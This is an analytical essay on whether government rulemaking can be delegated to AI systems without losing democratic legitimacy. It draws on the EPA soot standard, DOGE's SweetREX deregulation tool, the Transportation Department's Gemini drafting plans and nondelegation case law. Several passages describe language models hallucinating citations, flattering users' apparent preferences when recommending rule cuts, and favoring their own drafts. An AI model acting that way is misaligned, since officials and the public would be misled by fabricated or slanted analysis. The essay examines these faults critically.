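# Can Rulemaking Be Delegated to AI Systems Without Losing Democratic Legitimacy?

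## How regulations are made and what makes them legitimate

A regulation is a binding rule that an executive agency issues under a power the legislature gave it by statute, and rulemaking is the process of issuing one. In the United States, specialist agencies, not Congress, develop most of the detail of federal policy (Dudley, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*, 2021), and their rules bind the public as firmly as statutes do. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency adopting such a rule "stands in the place of Congress and makes law" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026).

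Agencies have begun to use AI in rulemaking. Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* mentions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intends to use AI in reviewing public comments and that the Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Whether regulations made this way can keep their democratic legitimacy depends on where that legitimacy comes from. A recent rule on air pollution passed through nearly every stage at which a regulation can gain or lose legitimacy.

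### One rule, from statute to court

In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the head of the EPA, the Administrator, to set national limits for common air pollutants. Congress left the numbers to the Administrator, asking for the level that, in the Administrator's "judgment", is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". One of these pollutants is fine particulate matter, or soot, which consists of particles of about 2.5 micrometers or less from sources such as coal plants and vehicle exhaust. In 2020 the Administrator under President Trump kept the annual average limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air. In 2024 the Administrator under President Biden lowered it to 9. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision on the lower limit, recounts how the number changed.

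EPA staff first drafted a supplement to the agency's 2019 assessment of the research and a second paper on what the evidence meant for the limit. An independent expert committee, which the statute requires, reviewed both drafts before the EPA published the final versions in May 2022. Its members agreed that 12 was too high, but a majority wanted a limit between 8 and 10 and a minority wanted one between 10 and 11. The Administrator makes the final decision and can depart from the committee's advice, but must explain any important departure.

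The public could then comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedure for making, amending or repealing a rule. The agency publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it, then takes comments, typically for at least 30 days. It must consider them before it publishes the final rule, along with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. Lawyers call this notice and comment. Agencies may skip it for guidance documents and military matters, among other things, or where it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Clean Air Act sets a similar procedure for air quality standards. The EPA published its soot proposal in January 2023, held a three-day online hearing and received nearly 700,000 comments, according to GAO's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for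 Particulate Matter* (2024), a report to Congress by its audit office.

Under a 1993 executive order, agencies also send their significant rules, as proposals and again in final form, to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Its staff check the rules against the President's policy preferences and examine the cost-benefit analysis. The EPA submitted the soot rule for this review and published the final version on March 6, 2024. In EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the Administrator explained the choice of 9 as a judgment about "placing the most weight on the strongest available evidence" while allowing for uncertainties.

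Congress can still undo a rule at this point. The Congressional Review Act gives it a fast-track procedure for passing a joint resolution of disapproval, which takes effect like any other law. Three House members introduced one against the soot rule, U.S. Congress' *H.J. Res. 117* (2024), on the day the rule appeared. A committee approved it 22 to 18 that September, but Plural Policy's *HJRES 117* (2024) records no vote of the full House. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) lists several resolutions that did become law, including some against federal land-use plans.

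States and industry groups meanwhile sued. Judges in such a case decide for themselves what the statute allows, but they do not choose the number. They review the agency's choice under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation. They base this review on the administrative record, which is the documents and evidence before the agency when it decided.

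The judges had already heard argument when President Trump returned to office and the government changed its position. The EPA first told them that it meant to write a replacement rule, then in November 2025 asked them to strike down the 2024 rule instead. They refused, and on June 26, 2026 they unanimously upheld the limit of 9. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the EPA's request as part of a wider effort by the administration to avoid notice and comment when it wants to repeal a rule. Industry groups asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to review the decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

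### Why legislatures delegate

Congress could have written "9 micrograms" into the statute, but it would then have had to weigh the epidemiology itself for each of six pollutants, and do so again as the research developed. Expertise, time and detail are the usual reasons for delegating, and they are good reasons. In *Article I, Section 1*, Rao, a federal judge, suggests that legislators also delegate to avoid responsibility for hard choices, and Eskridge, a law professor, accepts that delegation may make policymaking less accountable. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court allows such delegation as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power.

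Delegation creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who knows more about the task and may want something different. The principal struggles to tell good work from work that serves the agent's own ends. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast applied this idea to government in a 1987 article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization*. They argued that agencies become more expert than the politicians who oversee them, and that procedures such as notice and comment help the politicians catch up.

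The soot limit shows how hard the catching up can be. Two Administrators applied the same sentence of the statute. In 2020, the Administrator stressed the uncertainties in the studies and noted that the average pollution level across them, 13.5, was above the existing limit. In 2024, a different Administrator gave weight to newer studies that had found harm at lower concentrations. New science explains some of the difference, but some may have come from what each administration wanted, and few legislators or voters could say how much.

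Procedure narrows that gap, but it takes time and produces long documents. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) uses this same rule as an example. The EPA needed three years to change one number, and it wrote a 200-page preamble where Congress had asked for a "concise general statement". Caputo calls the problem the "capability-accountability trap". Government needs expertise to handle complex problems, expertise makes its decisions harder to oversee, and the procedures meant to restore oversight accumulate until they are hard to follow themselves. The paperwork is also the most obvious reason for an agency to want AI.

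### Legitimacy and accountability

People may accept a rule they dislike because of who made it, how they made it or how well it works. In the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's terms, decisions have input legitimacy when they express the will of the people they govern, and output legitimacy when they effectively serve those people's interests. Vivien Schmidt, writing about the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open, inclusive and accountable the decision-making process is. For regulations, these correspond roughly to legitimacy by authorization, by results and by process.

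The soot limit has legitimacy by authorization because elected legislators gave the decision to the Administrator, whom an elected President appoints. The link to Congress has legal force. When the EPA argued that its power to revise such limits had once been "inherent", the judges answered that agencies have only the authority Congress delegates.

The rule's legitimacy by process comes from the published proposal, the hearing, the 700,000 comments and the agency's answers. The EPA changed its position in 2025, but that was not enough to end the rule, because the people who had taken part in making it were entitled to take part in any repeal.

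The soot rule's legitimacy by results depends on how much it improves people's health. The EPA estimated that the lower limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths a year and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits, according to *Coalition Sues Trump EPA for Failure to Implement Life-Saving National Soot Standard* (2026), a press release from groups that want the rule enforced. These forecasts assume that the agency carries out the rule. They also played no part in the legal justification for the limit, which had to rest on other grounds because the courts do not let the EPA weigh costs when it sets these limits.

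Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. Mark Bovens's widely used definition describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A federal court in California was such a forum in July 2026, when the EPA had to defend its delay in identifying the areas that breach the new limit. The court rejected the EPA's arguments and ordered it to finish by February 6, 2027, according to Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*. Congressional committees are forums too. Lee Zeldin, the current Administrator, testified in May 2026 to the Senate subcommittee that handles the EPA's funding (photograph with Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*). An AI system could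 perhaps produce explanations for a committee, but it has no office or budget to lose, so someone else has to face the consequences if AI does the work.

### Four roles for an AI system

The AI systems that agencies now want to use for drafting are mostly large language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. They sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements, such as a citation to a study that doesn't exist. They can also be sycophantic, tending to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

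Giving work to an AI system adds another step to the chain of delegation, since Congress has to trust the agency's officials and the officials have to trust the system. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that automation might tighten control over delegated work, because a machine-learning algorithm needs a goal stated in mathematical terms and does not shirk or drift as thousands of human officials may. The argument suits a system that optimizes one measurable quantity, but it is weaker for a language model, which takes instructions in ordinary words and so has some of the same room for interpretation that the Clean Air Act left to two Administrators.

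How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose Congress has told the Secretary of Transportation to set a maximum stopping distance for heavy trucks that protects road users at reasonable cost, and the Department is now choosing the number.

- As an **assistant**, the AI system finds and sorts material. It collects crash reports and brake tests and groups the public comments by subject. Staff read what it finds and work out the policy.
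- As a **drafter**, it writes text for a policy that people chose. The Secretary has settled on 250 feet from 60 miles per hour, and the system writes the regulation and the preamble that defends it.
- As a **recommender**, it proposes the policy. It compares 250 feet with 280, weighs the crashes avoided against the cost of new brakes, and advises 250 feet with four years for manufacturers to comply. The Secretary can say no.
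- As a **decider**, it issues the rule with no human decision. It might set the distance at 250 feet, and shorten it the next year when new crash data come in, without anyone approving either step.

The boundaries between these tasks are not firm, because sorting, drafting and recommending can each affect the decision. If the assistant files a trucker's warning about brakes overheating on mountain roads under "general opposition" and nobody at the Department reads it, the sorting has changed what the Secretary knows. A drafter has to define "heavy truck", and the definition may settle whether tow trucks need new brakes. It may also cite a brake test that never took place, or leave out the evidence for 280 feet because the Secretary's staff seem to favor 250. If the Secretary always signs off on a recommender's advice without reading it, recommending is hard to distinguish from deciding.

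The roles also put different kinds of legitimacy at risk. An AI system acting as decider conflicts with authorization, because Congress gave the choice to the Secretary. An assistant leaves that choice with the Secretary but can damage the process, for instance by losing comments. Any of the roles can lead to a good or bad rule. These cases have too little in common for a single yes or no on "AI rulemaking". The question is which of the four roles an AI system may hold, at which stages of rulemaking, and under which checks, if the resulting rule is to remain democratically legitimate.

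## What legislatures and agencies already use AI for

Agencies mostly use AI as an assistant, though some officials want it to draft rules and recommend which ones to repeal. The broadest public list of AI uses is the US government's inventory, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles each year from agencies' own reports. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries in the latest edition, from April 2026, about twice the previous year's 1,757. Most entries involve work other than rulemaking, such as scientific research and office administration.

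Published counts of how many of these systems are running differ. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilot, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 deployed or piloted, 338 more than the register. Exactly 338 of the register's entries have no stage listed, so the two counts probably differ only in how they treat those entries. Depending on that treatment, between 41 and 50 percent of all entries are deployed or in pilot.

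Agencies designated 445 entries high-impact, a label for systems that materially affect people's rights. Agencies must test these systems, have someone independent review them and monitor them afterwards. They left the question about testing blank for 318 of the 445, according to AI Analytics, and reported that testing was complete for only 45. Agencies also differ widely in how often they apply the label. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave it to 215 of its 367 entries, and the Department of Health and Human Services to 2 of its 447.

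The inventory is a poor guide to how agencies use AI in rulemaking. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf products together rather than listing each use, so a lawyer's use of an ordinary chatbot to draft a preamble may not get its own entry. Much of the evidence on AI in rulemaking therefore comes from leaks, lawsuits and requests for government records.

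### Choosing rules to repeal

The largest plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran until May 2025. In July 2025 the Washington Post published a DOGE presentation on an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The tool would review 200,000 federal regulations and identify those the law no longer required. DOGE expected agencies to eliminate 100,000 of them, after some feedback from staff, by the first anniversary of President Trump's second inauguration. These figures come from *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. Agencies had until September 1 to finish their lists of regulations to eliminate, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*.

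DOGE said that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool to make "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations". Both figures come from a presentation promoting the tool, and a "decision" could be anything from a mark in a spreadsheet to a repeal that has taken effect.

More is public about the successor, SweetREX, named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. Democracy Forward, a legal group, sued for the records in October 2025 and later obtained presentations and instructions for HUD staff. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of these records, describes the process in detail.

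The software takes one section of a regulation at a time and fetches the statutes that the section cites as its authority. A language model then judges whether those statutes require the section and whether all or part of it should be removed. The findings go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Staff mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or, if the section needs some other procedure, "exclude".

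The form made it easier to delete a section than to keep one. DOGE told staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section against the model's recommendation had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential, but needed only one sentence to delete a section the model would have kept.

The model also applied nine criteria that DOGE had taken from an executive order and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Some of the criteria are legal, such as whether a section has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Others concern policy, such as whether the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, or whether the section impedes innovation. The official to whom Congress gave the power normally weighs these policy questions,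 so SweetREX is a recommender even though DOGE promised that agency teams would "make all the decisions".

Whether a statute *requires* a provision is also an odd test for a regulation, because Congress often requires an agency to act and leaves the content to the agency. The Clean Air Act requires a limit on soot, but it does not set that limit at 9 micrograms. A tool that flags whatever the statute does not require for possible deletion will tend to flag the choices Congress meant the agency to make.

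Nobody has shown publicly that SweetREX led to a repeal. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the records, who said that neither the records nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. HUD does not list the tool in its AI inventory and did not answer FedScoop's questions. The source also worried about sycophancy, because a model might favor cutting rules if its prompt suggests that the user wants them gone. DOGE boasted of using more than 8,000 words of prompt for this one task.

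*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that DOGE planned to take SweetREX to other agencies and that the tool was still in development in August 2025. The Treasury has separately reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). DOGE staff similarly used ChatGPT when choosing which humanities grants to cancel.

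More modest uses are easier to defend. In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended algorithmic tools for finding typographic errors, wrong cross-references and redundant rules. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool, built by Stanford researchers, that searched 500 million words of state statutes for provisions such as outdated reporting requirements. The researchers have worked with New York, California and Maryland to begin removing such provisions. In both examples AI assists people, who can check any item it lists by reading it.

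### Research

Agencies were using AI for research well before chatbots. According to Skerry, the Food and Drug Administration began experimenting in 2016 with AI that processes reports of harm from medicines, and found "previously undetected relationships" between certain drugs and bad outcomes. The Federal Aviation Administration has a program that searches flight, maintenance and environmental data for emerging risks. The Transportation Department's strategy, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, lists that program and names "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a goal. Either kind of finding might persuade officials that they need a new rule, but they still have to decide whether to write one.

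Ascher suggests that language models could also review the legal and policy literature, explain competing views and argue against a proposal before the agency publishes it. Skerry objects that agencies already know which rules they need, and that corporate and political opposition holds them up. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will revive stalled rules, but it doesn't undermine Ascher's case for testing proposals before publication. Skerry's objection to using AI to assemble the evidence is stronger, because staff would have to verify every item and look for omissions, which could take longer than doing the research themselves.

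### Drafting rules and preambles

In December 2025 more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers and division heads, attended a demonstration of rule drafting with the department's version of Google's Gemini. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and asked the audience for a topic. He typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a rule to public comment. ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use Gemini for drafting rules in a January 2026 report based on records and interviews with six staff members.

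One of them recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. That text is the part that binds the public, so Gemini had apparently written a justification for a rule without writing the rule. The presenter had given Gemini only a topic, so it had to choose a policy before it could defend one, which makes it at least a recommender when used this way.

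At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. The aim was quantity. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to notes of the meeting. The presenter in December had reportedly called much of what goes into preambles "word salad" and left staff to catch any hallucinations.

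The department expected employees to proofread the models' text, but it has fewer staff to do that. ProPublica found in federal data that by January 2026 the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees under Trump's second administration, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that under the plan the models would "do the deciding". The law still leaves the decision with the Secretary. But proofreading may correct errors in a text without changing its policy, so Ascher's worry is reasonable if nobody has chosen the policy beforehand.

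A staff member told ProPublica that the department had gone beyond the demonstration and already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time. ProPublica did not identify the rule, so outsiders cannot match it to anything the FAA has published since. CDO Magazine quotes Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury as saying of AI that "we're using it in making our rulemaking faster, more effective". It is less clear how far other agencies will follow. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one called it "a marketing thing".

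The department has since written down some of its safeguards. *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from this summer, requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. It doesn't specify how much time that employee should have, or whether the review covers the document's policy choices as well as its wording.

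SweetREX does more of the drafting than the Gemini demonstration did. Once staff have finished the spreadsheet, the software produces a marked-up copy of the regulation and two versions of the repeal: an ordinary proposed rule for public comment, and a direct final rule, a faster form that agencies use when they expect no serious objection. DOGE supplied both because the second took almost no extra effort, and said that lawyers would need to edit them. Its presentation claimed that the whole process would cut working time by 93 percent, a sales estimate that no trial in the records supports.

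### Sorting comments

Comment analysis is the most established use of AI in rulemaking. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* quotes Cary Coglianese recalling that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Software now sorts comments much faster.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is using a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of steps by itself, to group comments by subject and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from Lee (2026), *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The EPA also plans to use AI in reviewing comments.

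These systems assist staff in different ways. Grouping comments by subject can help staff find those about brakes or cost. Labeling a comment "support" or "oppose" treats it somewhat like a vote, but agencies do not decide by counting votes, and a relevant test result from one engineer may matter more than a thousand form letters.

SweetREX would have combined sorting with drafting. Under DOGE's plan, the software would group comments by argument, staff would select the arguments they wanted in the final rule, and a draft would arrive by email within a few minutes. In HUD records, DOGE estimated that analyzing and answering more than 100,000 comments takes 10 hours without AI and 12 minutes with it. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 10-hour figure was "wildly incorrect" because such reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. If so,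 the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but its designers knew little about the work they were automating.

Agencies do not always disclose when they use AI. Skerry notes that Student Defense, a legal group, has sued to learn whether the Education Department used AI to analyze and answer comments.

### Drafting bills and ordinances

Some legislators began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. In January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a nonbinding resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged the House to pay attention to AI. In Arizona, State Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help write a bill's short definition of a deepfake, which determines whom the law covers. The bill became law in 2024.

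In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Councilman Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for the draft and told the Associated Press that he submitted it to his 35 colleagues unchanged. He disclosed its origin only after it became law, saying that the council would otherwise never have voted on it. Rosário chose the policy and elected members approved the text, so ChatGPT served as a drafter. But the other members didn't know the text's origin when they voted, so they couldn't decide whether it called for a closer reading.

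Some governments have announced larger projects. In December 2023 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that the country would use ChatGPT to help prepare for membership of the European Union. The model was to translate the vast body of EU law into Albanian and identify where Albanian statutes needed to change, which would make it an assistant and perhaps a drafter. Most of the policy is already fixed, because a candidate country has to adopt the EU's rules.

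The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on the laws' effects. An AI system would then regularly recommend amendments, and the government expected to make laws up to 70 percent faster. The plan is a weak precedent for democracies because the country has no elected legislature with the power to pass laws.

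Professional drafting offices have been more cautious. Since 2022, staff throughout the US House of Representatives have had software that shows how a bill would change existing law. It uses language processing to interpret instructions such as "strike subsection (b)", but drafters still write the bill. By contrast, Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that officials planned for DOGE's SweetREX to write new federal statutes. A member of Congress would still have to introduce any such text, and majorities would have to pass it.

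### How good the drafts are

Descriptions of language models' weaknesses go out of date quickly. Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, told ProPublica that using Gemini to write regulations was like having "a high school intern" do it. In May 2026 Skerry compared AI to the predictive text on a smartphone. Ascher was more careful in April. He listed confident mistakes, sycophancy and answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but warned that such judgments can soon be out of date. The demonstration with the missing rule text is also a year old.

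None of these accounts rests on a systematic test of drafted rules. The staff who described the Gemini draft saw a single example, and Ascher concedes that a lawyer without technical training can hardly test models rigorously. To get better evidence on comments, Ascher suggests that an agency could have a model summarize the comments on a past rule and compare the result with the agency's own analysis at the time. An agency could test drafting the same way, by giving a model the evidence and policy choice behind a past rule and comparing the model's preamble with the published one. The rule would have to be too recent for the model to have seen in training.

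Language models tend to do best on tasks with clear limits. Ascher says they are often excellent at explaining legal and technical ideas that many people have written about, but weaker on specific facts unless they are given the relevant documents. They can also leave out important information, and fluent writing can make the omission hard to notice.

Summarizing one brake test is a limited task, and current models can probably do it well. Writing a preamble for the soot rule would require deciding which of many studies deserved the most weight, and the Administrator's case for 9 micrograms depended on that choice.

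The Transportation Department's presenter said Gemini can do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Even if it can, the rest may be the hardest part, or staff may have to redo much of the draft to find its errors. An agency could have an AI system check the draft too, but language models tend to favor their own output when they judge it against other text, so an agency that relied on one to compare drafts might discard the better draft.

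## Whether a legislature may grant rulemaking power to an AI system

So far, officials have used AI for work the law already gave them. Congress could go further and pass a statute that lets an AI system set a rule itself, such as the limit on soot or the stopping distance for trucks. The main constitutional limit on such a statute would be the nondelegation doctrine, which restricts how much lawmaking power Congress may hand to others. Its central test is easy to pass, but it covers only the guidance Congress gives, not whether an AI system may receive the power at all.

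### How much guidance a statute must give

The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the latest major decision on the doctrine, traces the test to *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the President to investigate production costs at home and abroad and to set tariffs that would "equalize" them. A taxpayer objected that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Court upheld the statute because it gave the President an "intelligible principle" to follow. That principle was close to a formula, since the tariff was to equal the difference between the two costs.

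In 1935 the Court struck down two grants of power that lacked such a principle. Congress had let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should (*Panama Refining v. Ryan*). It had also let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond general aims such as expanding the economy (*Schechter Poultry v. United States*). The Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

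Later cases show how little guidance is enough. The Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, reading each phrase in the context of the whole statute. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld the sentence of the Clean Air Act on which the soot limit rests. The justices read "requisite to protect the public health" to mean neither stricter nor weaker than necessary. Two Administrators later applied that same phrase and set different limits, 12 and 9 micrograms per cubic meter. *Whitman* also requires more guidance for broader powers. Congress must say more when it grants a power that affects the whole economy than when it lets an agency define a "country elevator" for storing grain.

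The doctrine seemed about to become stricter in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General decide how a new registration law applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed. The Court upheld this grant too, but four justices signaled that they wanted to revive the doctrine.

The Court had a chance to do so in *Consumers' Research* and declined by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone and internet carriers to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. For the first quarter of 2022, it charged them 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. Congress had set no maximum and told the FCC only to collect a "sufficient" amount. The challengers argued that a statute that raises money must contain a number, such as a tax rate or a cap.

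Justice Kagan's majority opinion answered that a number may constrain an agency less than words do. A cap of $5 trillion would have met the challengers' demand and left the FCC free to charge almost any amount. "Sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 pizzas. The word would still mean little if Congress had not said what the money was for, but Congress allowed the FCC to subsidize only services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes.

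The opinion gives the test in its fullest form. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power it delegates, and must supply standards that let courts and the public tell whether the agency obeyed. Judges could check whether a rule chosen by an AI system met those standards, because they would be comparing the rule with the statute.

Nothing since has changed the test. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that no justice had relied on the nondelegation doctrine. Justice Thomas, also dissenting, would limit the doctrine to rules under which the government can take someone's life, liberty or property. On that theory, Congress could probably let the President set national park entrance fees without any guidance,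 but not fines for truckers. Justice Gorsuch replied that the Constitution lists Congress's powers without dividing them in this way.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused, without explanation, to hear a challenge to an EPA rule on refrigerants that warm the climate (Clark, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, 2026). The company behind the case argued that Congress had given the EPA too much authority over a cap-and-trade program (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)*, 2026).

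### Finding new powers in old statutes

A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the Court may have lost interest in a stricter nondelegation doctrine because two other changes in the law already address the worry about broad grants of power.

In 2024, *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Under the earlier precedent, *Chevron* (1984), an agency could win as long as its reading was reasonable.

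The other is the major questions doctrine. An agency that claims an extraordinary power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. A statute that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" rules on student aid did not authorize canceling $430 billion of debt. A duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not authorize the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

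Both of these concern the power Congress did grant, whereas the nondelegation doctrine limits what it may grant. In the tariff case, the statute let the President "regulate … importation" in an emergency, and the majority held that those words did not include tariffs. Congress could change that result by adding the word "tariffs". Kavanaugh observed, however, that the challengers' nondelegation argument would have defeated the tariffs even if the statute had mentioned them.

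These limits matter more once agencies have AI. An agency lawyer could use a language model to search the entire United States Code for any phrase that might support a policy Congress has declined to pass. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that officials have strong incentives to "exploit any doubt in Congress's past work", and AI would make it easier for them to do so. If a court mistakenly found a power in an old statute, Congress would have difficulty taking it back because the President could veto the bill.

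The major questions doctrine offers some protection, because courts applying it are suspicious of a power that nobody noticed for decades. Chief Justice Roberts thought it telling that no President had used the emergency statute for tariffs in its half century. But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Three other justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

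The doctrine also applies only to large claims of power. Suppose a model finds fifty small powers in fifty old statutes, none important enough to count as a major question. A judge could still reject each reading under *Loper Bright*, but someone would have to notice each rule, have standing to challenge it and pay for the lawsuit. AI could make these challenges easier too, though probably by less than it eases the search for old powers, since a lawsuit takes more than research.

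### A database of broad grants

AI can also search for existing rules with weak statutory authority. DOGE's SweetREX did this one section at a time. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group that filed a brief on the challengers' side in *Consumers' Research*, has built a database covering most federal regulations. It links each part of the Code of Federal Regulations to the statutes it cites, and a language model labels each statute a "general" or a "specific" grant of authority. *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0* (McLaughlin and Scacchi, 2025) presents the database as a way to find "problematic regulations" and mentions President Trump's 2025 order that agencies identify and repeal unlawful regulations.

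McLaughlin and Scacchi's paper does not give the overall share of rules that rest on broad grants; they leave that to a separate explainer from the foundation. Any such figure calls for caution because several of their choices affect it. They count a statute that mixes general and specific language as general, which raises the share. They leave out the main body of income tax regulations, which the software could not process. They chose their model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, after testing several on 18 statutes that they had labeled by hand. It scored 94 percent, equivalent to 17 out of 18, which is encouraging, but 18 statutes is a small test for a model that has to sort the statutes behind a code of 190,000 pages.

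The labels also don't measure what a court would look for. The model's instructions define a specific grant as one that "explicitly instructs regulatory action". The Clean Air Act instructs the EPA to set a limit on soot, so the model might well label that grant specific even though the Act doesn't say what the limit should be. The database also treats each section of a statute separately, while judges look for guidance in the whole statute. It may be a useful index of which statutes agencies rely on most, but it can't show how many rules rest on an unconstitutional grant. Under the current test, that number is probably tiny.

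### Algorithms as measuring tools

Cary Coglianese's argument that an algorithm needs a stated goal applies to constitutional law as well as to control. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued in *Regulating by Robot* that Congress could authorize agencies to make rules by machine learning without violating the nondelegation doctrine.

They had in mind a system that chooses among versions of a rule by simulating their effects. Suppose OSHA's staff write several versions of a new workplace safety rule. Machine learning works out how each imaginary employer in a computer simulation would respond to each version if it wanted to maximize its profit. The system then selects the version that scores best on an objective function, a formula for whatever OSHA wants more or less of, such as the number of injuries avoided minus some amount for the cost of compliance.

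An AI system that makes rules cannot run without an objective. Coglianese and Lehr reasoned that if the courts accept a goal as loose as the "public interest", they must also accept one precise enough to compute. They added that the algorithm is only a measuring tool, and an official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish has not delegated anything to it. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, a case on radio station ownership, an appeals court let the FCC rely on a private company's measurements of local audiences because the FCC still decided what served the public interest.

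This argument has a gap even for the system they described. The intelligible principle has to come from Congress. If Congress asks only for safe workplaces and OSHA's engineers write the formula, the precision comes from OSHA. Under *Whitman*, an agency cannot fix an unconstitutionally vague statute by adopting limits of its own. Coglianese and Lehr expected that if Congress deliberately authorized machine learning, it would also supply a clear goal. This prediction about Congress is plausible, but it doesn't follow from how the algorithms work.

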